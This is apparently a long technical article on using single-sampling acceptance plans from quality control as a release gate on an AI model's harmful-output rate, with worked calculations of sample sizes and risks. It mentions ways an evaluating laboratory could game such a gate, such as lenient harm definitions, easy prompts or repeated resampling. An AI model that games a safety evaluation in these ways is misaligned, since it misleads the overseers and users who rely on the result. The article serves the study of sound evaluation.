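# Single-sampling acceptance plans as a release gate on an AI model's harmful-output rate

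## What acceptance sampling is and how it applies to a model release

Acceptance sampling is a method of quality control in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on that count. Manufacturers have used it since the 1920s, mostly where testing every item would cost too much or destroy the goods. An AI laboratory must likewise decide whether to release a finished model or hold it back after examining only a finite number of its outputs.

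*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how laboratories usually test a model before release. They assemble adversarial prompts, score the model's responses for harmfulness, compare the result with earlier versions or a threshold, and publish it as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Acceptance sampling adds a decision rule to this routine. The laboratory fixes in advance how many outputs it will test and how many harmful ones it will tolerate, and it can then calculate how often the rule will pass a bad model or fail a good one.

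### A factory example

A lot is the batch being judged. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines it as a collection of pieces from a common source that a producer offers together for inspection. Each piece is an item, and an item that fails a written requirement is defective. The requirement may be a number, such as the minimum brightness of a lamp, or something looser, such as an accepted standard of workmanship. Either way, the inspector records only whether the item passes or fails.

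A single-sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The inspector tests one sample of n items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective.

Dodge and Romig give an example with a lot of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a lot in which 3% of the pieces are defective. Normally, 0.45% of the pieces the factory makes are defective. Their plan is to inspect a sample of 170 pieces (n = 170) and accept the lot if no more than two are defective (c = 2).

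This plan can go wrong in two ways. The inspector may happen to find only one or two bad pieces in a lot that contains 30, and the buyer then accepts poor goods. The chance of this is the consumer's risk, which the plan limits to 10%. The inspector may also happen to pick three bad pieces when the factory is running normally, and the buyer then rejects a good lot. The chance of this is the producer's risk, here 4.2%. The operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate, shows both risks.

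Other plans would protect this buyer equally well. The inspector could test 75 pieces and allow no defects, or 125 and allow one, or 210 and allow three. But these plans reject good lots at different rates. When the factory is running normally, the zero-defect plan fails 28.7% of its lots, the one-defect plan 10.9%, and the three-defect plan 1.6%. In this comparison, allowing no defects reduces testing but rejects more good lots, without giving the buyer any extra protection.

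Dodge and Romig also point out that the number of defects in the sample is used only to choose an action, not to estimate the lot's quality. A lot that passes with two defects is treated the same as one that passes with none.

### Origins and current standards

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, set out the theory of acceptance sampling in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). They described a method meant to give the consumer a definite barrier against defective material at the least inspection expense. By their account, the idea of the consumer's risk, with its associated tolerance for bad lots, dates from 1924. The practice spread because of the Second World War. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), a Bell Laboratories history, traces the American military's sampling system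 to the need to assure the quality of wartime material, and names Dodge among the main contributors to its final form.

That system became MIL-STD-105, a book of tables from which a buyer could read off n and c. The Department of Defense cancelled the last version in February 1995, and the cancellation notice, *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1)* (1995), referred future buyers to civilian standards such as ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. The current edition of Z1.4 dates from 2003, and ASQ, the American quality society that publishes it, reaffirmed it in 2018. The international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 text in January 2026. The basic tables have hardly changed. Fortini (2026), in *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling*, notes that both successors keep those of the military standard, whose final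 form dates from 1963. The vocabulary has changed more. "Nonconforming" replaced "defect", and AQL, once the "acceptable quality level", now stands for "acceptance quality limit".

It would be a mistake for a laboratory to take its plan from either of these standards, because both are meant for a different situation. ISO intends its tables for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. Much of the consumer's protection comes from switching rules, under which the inspector moves to stricter plans, or stops accepting lots on the basis of samples, when quality deteriorates from lot to lot. ISO's summary describes the aim as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep average quality at or above the agreed level. A laboratory releases only a handful of models a year, and each is in effect a new production process, so there is no continuing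 series to which the switching rules could apply.

There are better precedents for a one-off decision. An American standard, ASQC's *Sampling Procedures And Tables For Inspection Of Isolated Lots By Attributes* (1988), covers lots that do not belong to a series. Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) had already addressed the same problem for the US nuclear programme. It kept the military plans unchanged but had users choose among them by starting from the worst quality the purchaser could tolerate in an individual lot, rather than from a level that is satisfactory as a long-run average. An AI laboratory can also work without tables. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to choose two points on the OC curve, one for good quality and one for bad, and solve for the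 n and c that fit them. This is the natural method for a model release because it makes the laboratory state both risks openly.

### Translating the terms

Most of the factory vocabulary carries over directly.

| In the factory | In a model release | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Trial | One input from a stated source, the model's output, and a label for that output |
| Defect | Harmful output | An output that meets a written definition of harm |
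| Fraction defective | Harmful-output rate (p) | The probability that one trial yields a harmful output |
| Inspector | Judge | The person, classifier or language model that labels outputs |
| Lot | Future use | Everything the model will produce for users after release |
| Producer | Laboratory | The party that loses if a good model fails |
| Consumer | Users and the public | The people who bear the harm if a bad model passes |
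| AQL | Acceptable rate (p1) | A rate at which the model should nearly always pass |
| LTPD or RQL | Rejectable rate (p2) | A rate at which the model should nearly always fail |

The producer's risk is the probability that a model at the acceptable rate fails the gate, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a model at the rejectable rate passes it. The laboratory has to define what counts as one trial, because the measured rate depends on whether a trial is a single response, a whole conversation or a long attack by a skilled person.

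Some parts of acceptance sampling don't apply well to a model release. When a lot fails in Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors check every remaining piece and replace the bad ones, so a failed lot ends up with fewer bad pieces than a lot that passed. A failed model has no remaining pieces to inspect. The laboratory can retrain it or add filters, but the result is a different product, and the old test provides little information about it.

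Dodge and Romig also warn that sampling may be the wrong tool for a characteristic of vital importance if inspecting every piece is feasible. It is never feasible for a model, because nobody can inspect outputs that do not exist yet. A laboratory therefore cannot switch to full inspection for the gravest harms, where a factory would have been least willing to rely on a sample.

Dodge and Romig thought it did not matter whether the buyer or the seller inspected the rest of a failed lot, since the buyer would probably pay for it either way. In a model release, the laboratory often builds the model, tests it and decides whether to release it, while the consumer's risk falls on people who had no part in choosing the plan. Kaur argues that this makes independent evaluation necessary, and that no improvement in method can remove the conflict of interest.

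### Why a model is a process

The probability of finding a given number of defective items in a sample depends on what the sample represents. The statistical software company SAS sets out the standard distinction between Type A and Type B sampling. In Type A sampling, the sample represents one finite lot with a fixed number of defective items. Each item the inspector removes changes the proportion of defective items among those left, so the number found in the sample follows a hypergeometric distribution. In Type B sampling, the sample represents a process that produces defective items with a constant probability p. Each draw is independent, so the number found follows a binomial distribution.

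In Dodge and Romig's example, the consumer's risk concerns a lot of 1,000 with exactly 30 bad pieces, while the producer's risk concerns a process that produces 0.45% bad pieces. An exact calculation gives the lot a 9.1% chance of passing, slightly under the 10% ceiling because Dodge and Romig round their sample sizes. For a process that produces 3% bad pieces, the binomial distribution gives the same plan an 11.3% chance of passing. The gap is this wide only because the sample uses up 17% of the lot. Minitab's *Data considerations for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* treats the binomial as adequate once the lot is at least ten times the size of the sample, and a widely used model will produce far more outputs than any laboratory can test. A release gate therefore uses the binomial. The tested outputs can be a tiny fraction of future use without weakening the test, because its strength depends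 on the absolute number of trials.

The more important reason for calling a model a process is that the outputs that would make up its lot do not yet exist when it is tested. A language model normally generates each response by sampling at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Most of the prompts it will receive in use have also not been written yet.

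*Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co, 2026) applies the Z1.4 tables to a different problem, checking a batch of work that AI agents have already completed. Such a batch is almost exactly like a factory lot, because it is finite and a reviewer could read all of it.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought this difference fundamental. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he called a study enumerative if its purpose is action on the material at hand, and analytic if its purpose is action on the process that made the material. To tell them apart, he asked whether a 100% sample would answer the question. Assaying a whole shipload of ore would show what the ore is worth, so that study is enumerative. A trial of two wheat varieties is analytic, because even harvesting every plot would not show which to plant next year, when the weather will be different.

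By this criterion, a release decision is analytic, because a laboratory can run its model on every prompt in a benchmark, a 100% sample, and still not know the harmful-output rate in use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a selection from that population.

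Deming went further and argued that the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem cannot be computed. No statistical method extends a result to conditions outside the range of the test. This is a problem for anyone who wants a release gate with guarantees. In one of his examples, a large airline wrote to assure him that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. Deming objected that past tests cannot cover all future conditions.

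If the product is a process, the two risks of a sampling plan are conditional. The binomial calculation assumes that p is constant, and Deming's point is that no amount of test data can establish that p will stay constant once conditions change. A model at the rejectable rate therefore passes with the stated probability only if future inputs resemble the source from which the laboratory drew its trials. Kaur reaches much the same position about AI, treating a harm rate as a property of the model together with the method of eliciting outputs, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumed attacker and aim) and the sampling protocol. On that account, a change in any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same.

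After the airline's letter, Deming resolved to make the subject expert specify in advance the range of stresses for each test, and to explain that the results would hold only within that range. The equivalent for a laboratory is a written description of its input source, the population of prompts or conversations from which it draws its trials. People who know the users then have to judge whether that population resembles future use.

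### What the guarantees assume

Dodge and Romig assume that a factory's product is uniform, that the sample is random, and that the inspector never overlooks a defect. Applying acceptance sampling to a model release requires equivalent assumptions, and also that the trials are independent and the test is run only once.

- The model stays fixed. If the laboratory changes the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters after the test, the result describes a product that nobody is using.
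- The laboratory draws its trials at random from the inputs that matter. Otherwise the test measures the harmful-output rate on the wrong prompts.
- The trials are independent. If similar prompts tend to fail together, n trials carry less information than their number suggests.
- The judge labels every output correctly. Missed harms help bad models to pass, and false alarms cause good ones to fail.
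- The laboratory runs the test once. If it can keep drawing new samples until one passes, almost any model will get through in the end.

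## Defining a harmful output and setting the two rates and the two risks

A laboratory needs to decide what counts as a harmful output and what counts as one trial before it can sensibly choose the two rates and two risks behind its plan. It cannot settle any of these choices with statistics, because they are judgements about harm and cost, and it must make them before it sees any results.

### A definition that a judge can apply

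Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, will find a higher harmful-output rate in the same model. A rejectable rate of 0.5% is therefore meaningful only with a stated definition of harm, and a laboratory that changes the definition to count fewer outputs as harmful after setting the rate makes the gate easier to pass.

A laboratory worried about fraud might define a harmful output as a response containing a message that impersonates a real organisation, asks for money or login details, and is ready to send after trivial editing. "Helps with fraud" would be too vague, since two careful judges would read it differently. The written definition also has to cover awkward cases, such as a refusal followed by the message, a message inside a short story, or a message too clumsy to fool anyone. Otherwise the judge will have to decide them during the test.

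For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the benchmarking consortium MLCommons has annotators score each response on two scales, one for legitimizing harm and one for enabling it. A separate document defines which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can change that definition without rewriting the annotators' instructions. A laboratory that does the same can also reclassify old results when its standards change, provided it fixes the definition for each release before testing starts.

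### Why each severity class needs its own gate

Factories count dangerous faults separately from scratches. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the last major revision of the military tables, sorts defects into critical, major and minor. Critical defects include those likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product. For example, the munitions specification *MIL-W-60425 (MU)* requires inspectors to check every item for critical defects, but allows sampling at an AQL of 0.40% for each major defect and 0.65% for each minor one.

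Pooling all harmful outputs into a single rate can make the more dangerous of two models more likely to pass. Suppose a gate tests 1,000 outputs and allows up to ten harmful ones of any kind. Model A gives a mildly harmful answer in 1% of trials and never a gravely harmful one. Model B gives a mildly harmful answer in 0.5% of trials and a gravely harmful one in 0.1%. Model B has the lower pooled rate, 0.6% against 1%, so it passes about 96% of the time, compared with 58% for Model A. A separate gate for grave outputs, with 3,000 trials and none allowed, would pass Model B about 5% of the time and Model A every time.

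Pooling across topics can hide just as much. MLCommons's general safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), gives its top grade to a model if no more than 0.1% of its responses across all hazard categories are violations. If the twelve categories were equal in size, a model could earn that grade with a 1.2% violation rate in one category and no violations in the others. MLCommons also grades each category separately, which would reveal the high rate in that category.

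Pooling is easier to defend when the harms share a scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A limit also has to become stricter as its category becomes narrower, because a laboratory that splits one harm class into five and gives each the old limit allows five times as much harm.

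No such common scale exists for fraud, discrimination and help with a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists as unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Some established methods let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Separate gates prevent this because a model that fails any one of them is not released, but they also give a good model more chances to fail.

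### What counts as one trial

A model's harmful-output rate depends on the trial unit. In the table, each response or action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and a longer trial counts as harmful if any response or action in it is harmful.

| Trial unit | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|
| One response | 0.10% |
| One prompt, answered five times | 0.50% |
| One conversation of 20 responses | 1.98% |
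| One agent task of 200 actions | 18.1% |

A real laboratory cannot convert between units this easily, because harmful responses tend to cluster in the same conversations. If every response is harmful in any conversation that has one harmful response, the rate per conversation could be as low as 0.1%. The laboratory therefore has to run the test in the unit it cares about. If it publishes the rate in only one unit, outsiders may also be unable to convert it. Kaur notes that nobody can work out Claude 2's rate per response from the rate per prompt that Anthropic published.

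The best unit is usually the one in which people are exposed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For a chatbot, the natural unit is a response or a conversation, and for an agent it is a completed task.

Deliberate attacks need a larger unit than a single prompt. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting the hundred prompts separately would make the test look a hundred times larger than it was. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics in its own favour.

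### From a rate to harm per day

A rate such as 0.1% is hard to judge until it is multiplied by the volume of use. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, the trial unit is one conversation, and the class of harm is moderately serious, like the fraudulent messages above. The previous model, still in service, has a rate of 0.2%.

| Model | Harmful-output rate | Harmful conversations per day | Change from the previous model |
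|---|---|---|---|
| At the acceptable rate (p1) | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 fewer |
| Previous model | 0.2% | 20,000 | – |
| At the rejectable rate (p2) | 0.5% | 50,000 | 30,000 more |

These two rates are defensible for this class of harm. A model at the acceptable rate would halve the present harm, so rejecting it would do real damage, while a model at the rejectable rate would more than double the present harm. The same rates would be far too high for a grave class of harm. If even one case a day were too many, the rejectable rate would have to be below one in 10 million, which is too low for plain sampling to test.

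The multiplication is valid only if the test conversations resemble ordinary traffic; a rate measured on hostile prompts applies only to the hostile share of use. Not every harmful output leads to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark results as signs that a capability exists, but as poor measures of how likely or serious its use would be. For example, most fraudulent messages a model writes may never be sent, but one that is sent may ruin somebody.

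Comparison with the previous model is useful but not enough on its own. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release looks acceptable beside the last while the total risk climbs. If every model may be 10% worse than its predecessor, the rate more than doubles in eight releases. Total harm also grows with use, so five times the traffic at the same rate means five times the harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. AILuminate uses both relative and absolute standards. Its middle grades depend on a comparison with a reference model, but the top grade requires the fixed rate of 0.1%. A laboratory could likewise use its previous model to help choose the rates, and also set a ceiling on daily harm that stays fixed whatever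 the previous model's rate.

If the acceptable rate is 0.1%, the test should seldom raise a false alarm about a model with that rate. This does not entitle the laboratory to cause 10,000 harmful conversations a day. Similarly, under the 1963 military standard, an agreed AQL gave suppliers no right to deliver units they knew to be defective. A laboratory that finds three harmful outputs in a test that allows six has passed, but it should still repair the three faults. The repaired model then needs a new test.

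### Setting the two risks from costs

Dodge and Romig used a consumer's risk of 10%, and many industrial plans pair that with a producer's risk of 5%. There is no particular reason to use these numbers for an AI release. Kaur derives a standard from the losses caused by the two mistakes. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. The laboratory should release the model only if, after the test, the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be at most 1 to 100.

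Kaur applies this rule to tests that find no harmful outputs at all. From even odds and with L at 100, a laboratory needs 915 clean trials to favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% strongly enough, and 92,097 if both rates are a hundred times lower. The rule extends easily to a gate that tolerates a few harmful outputs. Treat the model as either good (at the acceptable rate) or bad (at the rejectable rate). A pass then changes the odds that it is bad as follows:

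odds after a pass = odds before the test × consumer's risk ÷ (1 − producer's risk)

If the starting odds are again even, L is 100, and the producer's risk is 5%, then the consumer's risk divided by 0.95 must be at most 0.01, so the consumer's risk can be at most 0.95%. The traditional consumer's risk of 10% would leave odds of about 1 to 9.5, roughly ten times too high.

That 0.95% is a break-even point, and a sensible laboratory would aim lower. With one needless delay as the unit of loss, never releasing anything has an expected loss of 0.5, because half the candidates are good. A gate with a consumer's risk of 0.95% has the same expected loss, 0.475 from wrong releases and 0.025 from needless delays, so it is no better than never releasing. Cutting the consumer's risk to 0.5% lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.275. Cutting the producer's risk from 5% to 1% instead would lower it by only about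 0.02. Because a wrong release is so much worse than a needless delay, the laboratory should use its extra trials to reduce the consumer's risk.

The inputs are the weak point of this calculation, because nobody can observe L or the starting odds. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will also set L too low, since most of the losses from a bad release fall on other people. Under Kaur's reporting template, laboratories publish both numbers alongside the result, so that outsiders can at least redo the calculation with their own values.

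### What the risks mean, and the models in between

A consumer's risk of 0.5% means that a model at the rejectable rate has a 0.5% chance of passing. The share of released models that are bad also depends on the share of candidates that are bad. With the producer's risk at 5%, if nine candidates in ten are bad, about 1 in 22 of those that pass will be bad. If only one candidate in a hundred is bad, about 1 in 19,000 of those that pass the same gate will be bad. Likewise, the share of failed models that were good depends on more than the producer's risk.

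Neither guarantee covers models whose harmful-output rates fall between the two chosen rates. The plan that fits the numbers above, about 3,130 trials with at most six harmful outputs, passes a model with the same 0.2% rate as its predecessor about 57% of the time. It passes a model at 0.3% about 17% of the time. Moving the two rates closer together narrows the range not covered by either guarantee, but requires more trials.

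Safety regulators also use pairs of limits, but they treat risks between the limits differently. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A sampling plan has no such requirement for a model whose harmful-output rate falls between the plan's two rates. A laboratory that wants one has to write it into its release policy, for instance by requiring every model that passes to have all reasonably practicable safeguards as well.

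### The argument over explicit thresholds

Choosing a rejectable rate means saying publicly how much harm is too much, and experts disagree about whether AI developers should put a number on that. Koessler and colleagues make the main case for doing so. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm to society, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. Developers more often use capability thresholds, which name abilities that trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly and lets a company compare different dangers on one scale. Perhaps most usefully, setting it in advance makes it harder for the company to decide after seeing the results that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

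Koessler and colleagues' main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen. A fixed limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates, a concern that *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also records. Somebody also has to decide how much a life is worth and how to weigh harms against benefits, although companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions rather than determine them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds.

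A gate on the harmful-output rate avoids part of the first objection, because a laboratory can measure how often a model writes a fraudulent message far more reliably than it can forecast losses from fraud. But the gate limits the model's behaviour, and the link between that behaviour and harm in society remains a matter of judgement. A laboratory may also still be tempted to cheat, by choosing a lenient definition or easy prompts instead of a low estimate. It therefore seems reasonable to let a failure block a release automatically, but to treat a pass as only one of the conditions for release.

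By 2026 the idea of thresholds had wide support, but few thresholds were numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its policy never defined "severe harm". Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds, applied them inconsistently, and often left out the safety margins that European guidance requires. In September, Jackson and colleagues reported that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes help with biological weapons, were still too vague to enforce consistently. Research such as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) aims to replace them with measurable probabilities. Numbers are also hard to borrow from other fields. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, but the OECD's *Risk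 thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the AI Action Summit, advises readers to "Beware the analogy".

The law has not filled the gap. California's SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI since August 2026, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that it still does so partly against the companies' own criteria. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose choices such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without dictating the answers. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026. It puts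 the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, and says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

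## Computing the sample size and the acceptance number

Once a laboratory has chosen its two rates and two risks, it can calculate the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The example from here on uses the rates from the fraud case, an acceptable rate (p1) of 0.1% and a rejectable rate (p2) of 0.5%, and limits both risks to 5%. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) sets the same two risk limits for European measuring instruments. By the earlier cost calculation, the consumer's risk should be much lower than 5%, and the extra trials needed to achieve that cost fairly little.

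### The probability of passing

Suppose a laboratory runs n independent trials on a model with harmful-output rate p. The probability of exactly d harmful outputs is

P(d) = C(n, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

where C(n, d) is the number of ways of choosing which d of the n trials are the harmful ones. The model passes if the count is anything from 0 to c, so

P(pass) = P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c)

Plotting this sum against p gives the OC curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. That plan accepts a lot with 1% defective items 99.8% of the time, one with 5% defective 73.9% of the time, and one with 12% defective 11.5% of the time.

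When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer with less work. It needs only the expected number of harmful outputs, m = n × p:

P(pass) ≈ e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᶜ/c!)

For example, a model at the acceptable rate would produce 1.9 harmful outputs on average in 1,900 trials. The Poisson probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 harmful outputs are 15.0%, 28.4%, 27.0%, 17.1% and 8.1%. They add up to 95.6%, which matches the exact binomial answer to one decimal place.

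The Department of Defense used the Poisson formula for samples larger than 80 in the 1989 edition of its tables. Lawler (1994) pointed out in a US Army manual, *Lot Acceptance Via Attributes Sampling (LAVAS) User's Guide*, that personal computers had removed any need to accept the approximation's error. The approximation is still useful because it shows how n depends on the two rates more clearly than the exact formula does.

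A plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

- P(pass) at p1 must be at least 1 − producer's risk, here 95%.
- P(pass) at p2 must be at most the consumer's risk, here 5%.

NIST writes these as equations, but n and c are whole numbers and will almost never satisfy both exactly. *Developing Double Sampling Plans for Attributes to Meet Sample Size Criteria* (Rangarajan, Beitler and Leavenworth, 1984) describes two methods for choosing a plan anyway. Cameron's 1952 method picks the plan that comes closest to both points, while Guenther's 1969 method accepts only plans whose risks are no higher than those specified. A release gate should use Guenther's, because a laboratory that has promised a consumer's risk of at most 5% cannot accept a plan with a risk of 5.4%.

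### Searching for the plan

Guenther's method is a brute-force search:

1. Start with c = 0.
2. Raise n until a model at p2 passes no more than 5% of the time.
3. At that n, check whether a model at p1 passes at least 95% of the time. If it does, stop.
4. If it doesn't, raise c by one and return to step 2.

A larger n at step 3 would not help, because extra trials with the same c make a good model more likely to fail. The search in the example goes as follows.

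| c | Smallest n that meets the consumer's risk | Largest n that meets the producer's risk | Producer's risk at the smallest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 51 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 947 | 355 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 818 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 1,367 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 1,829 | 1,971 | 3.8% |

For c = 0 to 3, the consumer's condition requires more trials than the producer's condition allows. At c = 4, any n from 1,829 to 1,971 meets both conditions, so the smallest plan is 1,829 trials with at most four harmful outputs. Taylor proved in *Selecting Efficient Single Stage and Double Stage Attribute Sampling Plans* that among the single-sampling plans that meet both conditions, one is always the most efficient, even if the inspector stops early once the result is certain.

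The running example uses n = 1,900 and c = 4, written (1,900, 4). Its producer's risk is 4.4% and its consumer's risk is 4.0%. The 71 trials above the minimum provide a margin on both sides. If a server fault destroys 50 results at random, the remaining 1,850 trials still satisfy both inequalities.

Rounding up to 2,000 trials would not work, because no plan of that size meets both risk limits. With c = 4, the producer's risk rises to 5.3%, and with c = 5, the consumer's risk is 6.7%. The next workable plan needs 2,100 trials and allows five harmful outputs. More trials help only when c is right for the new n, so a laboratory that changes its sample size has to run the search again.

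Software will do this in a moment. *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans* (Kiermeier, 2008) describes a free R package whose `find.plan` function takes the two points and raises n from 1 until both inequalities hold. The user has to select the binomial distribution both when designing the plan and when checking it. In a worked example in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the function finds the plan (51, 5) for a finite lot of 500 items with a consumer's risk of at most 20%. Under the binomial distribution, the same plan has a risk of 20.3%, so the software reports that it cannot meet the requirement.

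Whether a count of exactly c passes or fails is also worth checking. The documentation for JMP's *Acceptance Single Sampling Plan* (2026), a commercial tool, defines the producer's risk as the chance of "at least the allowed number of failures". Taken literally, that would fail a model with exactly four harmful outputs, and the producer's risk of the running plan would be 12.5% instead of 4.4%.

### The OC curve of the running plan

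The table gives the OC curve of (1,900, 4) beside that of (598, 0), the plan from the first row of the search.

| True harmful-output rate | Chance of passing (1,900, 4) | Chance of passing (598, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.7% | 74.2% |
| 0.1% (acceptable) | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 30.2% |
| 0.25% | 48.5% | 22.4% |
| 0.3% | 32.7% | 16.6% |
| 0.4% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% (rejectable) | 4.0% | 5.0% |
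| 1% | 0.004% | 0.25% |

The running plan passes a model at 0.25% about half the time, and a model at 0.2%, the rate of the previous model in the fraud example, two times in three. A laboratory that considers this too lenient should lower the rejectable rate and redo the search. Lowering c to 3 without redoing the search would raise the producer's risk to 12.5%.

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is bad by consumer's risk ÷ (1 − producer's risk), the formula given earlier. Here that is 0.040 ÷ 0.956, or about 1/24. If half of all candidate models are at the rejectable rate and half at the acceptable rate, about one in 25 of those that pass will be bad. That may be tolerable for a mild harm, but it is well above the 1 to 100 odds required in the cost calculation.

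Lowering the consumer's risk costs less than one might expect. With the producer's risk still at most 5%, the smallest plans are:

| Consumer's risk at most | c | Smallest n (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1,335 |
| 5% | 4 | 1,830 |
| 1% | 6 | 2,910 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 3,130 |

With the same two rates, cutting the consumer's risk tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, takes only 71% more trials, because the chance that a bad model passes falls roughly exponentially as the test grows. The last row is the plan from the cost calculation. For a real release, it would usually be a better choice than the running example, whose smaller numbers are easier to check by hand.

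### Allowing no harmful outputs

If c = 0, the model passes only if every trial is clean, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the consumer's risk at p2 and taking logarithms gives the sample size directly:

n = ln(consumer's risk) ÷ ln(1 − p2), rounded up

For a 5% risk and a rejectable rate of 0.5%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0050125 = 597.6, so the laboratory needs 598 trials.

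The rule of three comes from the same formula. When p2 is small, ln(1 − p2) is almost exactly −p2, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3 ÷ p2. Equivalently, n clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, with 95% confidence. The rule would give 600 trials here and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the exact answer for 0.1%, which is 2,995, for the false alarms of an AI-text detector. The 3 applies only to a 5% risk, and becomes 2.3 for a 10% risk, 4.6 for 1% and 5.3 for 0.5%.

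Drug regulators also rely on the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant suffered. The stated frequency of that side effect may then be higher than its real one. The limit can also exceed a model's real rate of harmful output, because finding no harmful output in 598 trials is consistent with a rate of zero as well as a rate of 0.5%.

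At the rejectable rate, (598, 0) and (1,900, 4) protect users about equally well, and the first needs less than a third of the trials. But the zero-failure plan fails a model at the acceptable rate 45% of the time. To pass it 95% of the time, a model would need a rate below about 0.0086%, or 1/58 of the rejectable rate. The zero-failure plan is also weaker against very bad models. It would pass one in 400 models with a rate of 1%, compared with about one in 28,000 under (1,900, 4).

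The attraction of c = 0 may be partly psychological. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* blames its popularity on "the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". Nevertheless, it is the right choice in some circumstances:

- One harmful output would block the release whatever the plan allowed. If a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in one trial out of 3,000, no laboratory should ship it on the grounds that c was 4.
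- Good models are expected to have rates far below the rejectable one, by a factor of 58 or more with both risks at 5%. The producer's risk is then small anyway.
- Trials are very expensive, as when each one is a week's attack by an expert, and the laboratory would rather delay some good models than pay for a larger test.

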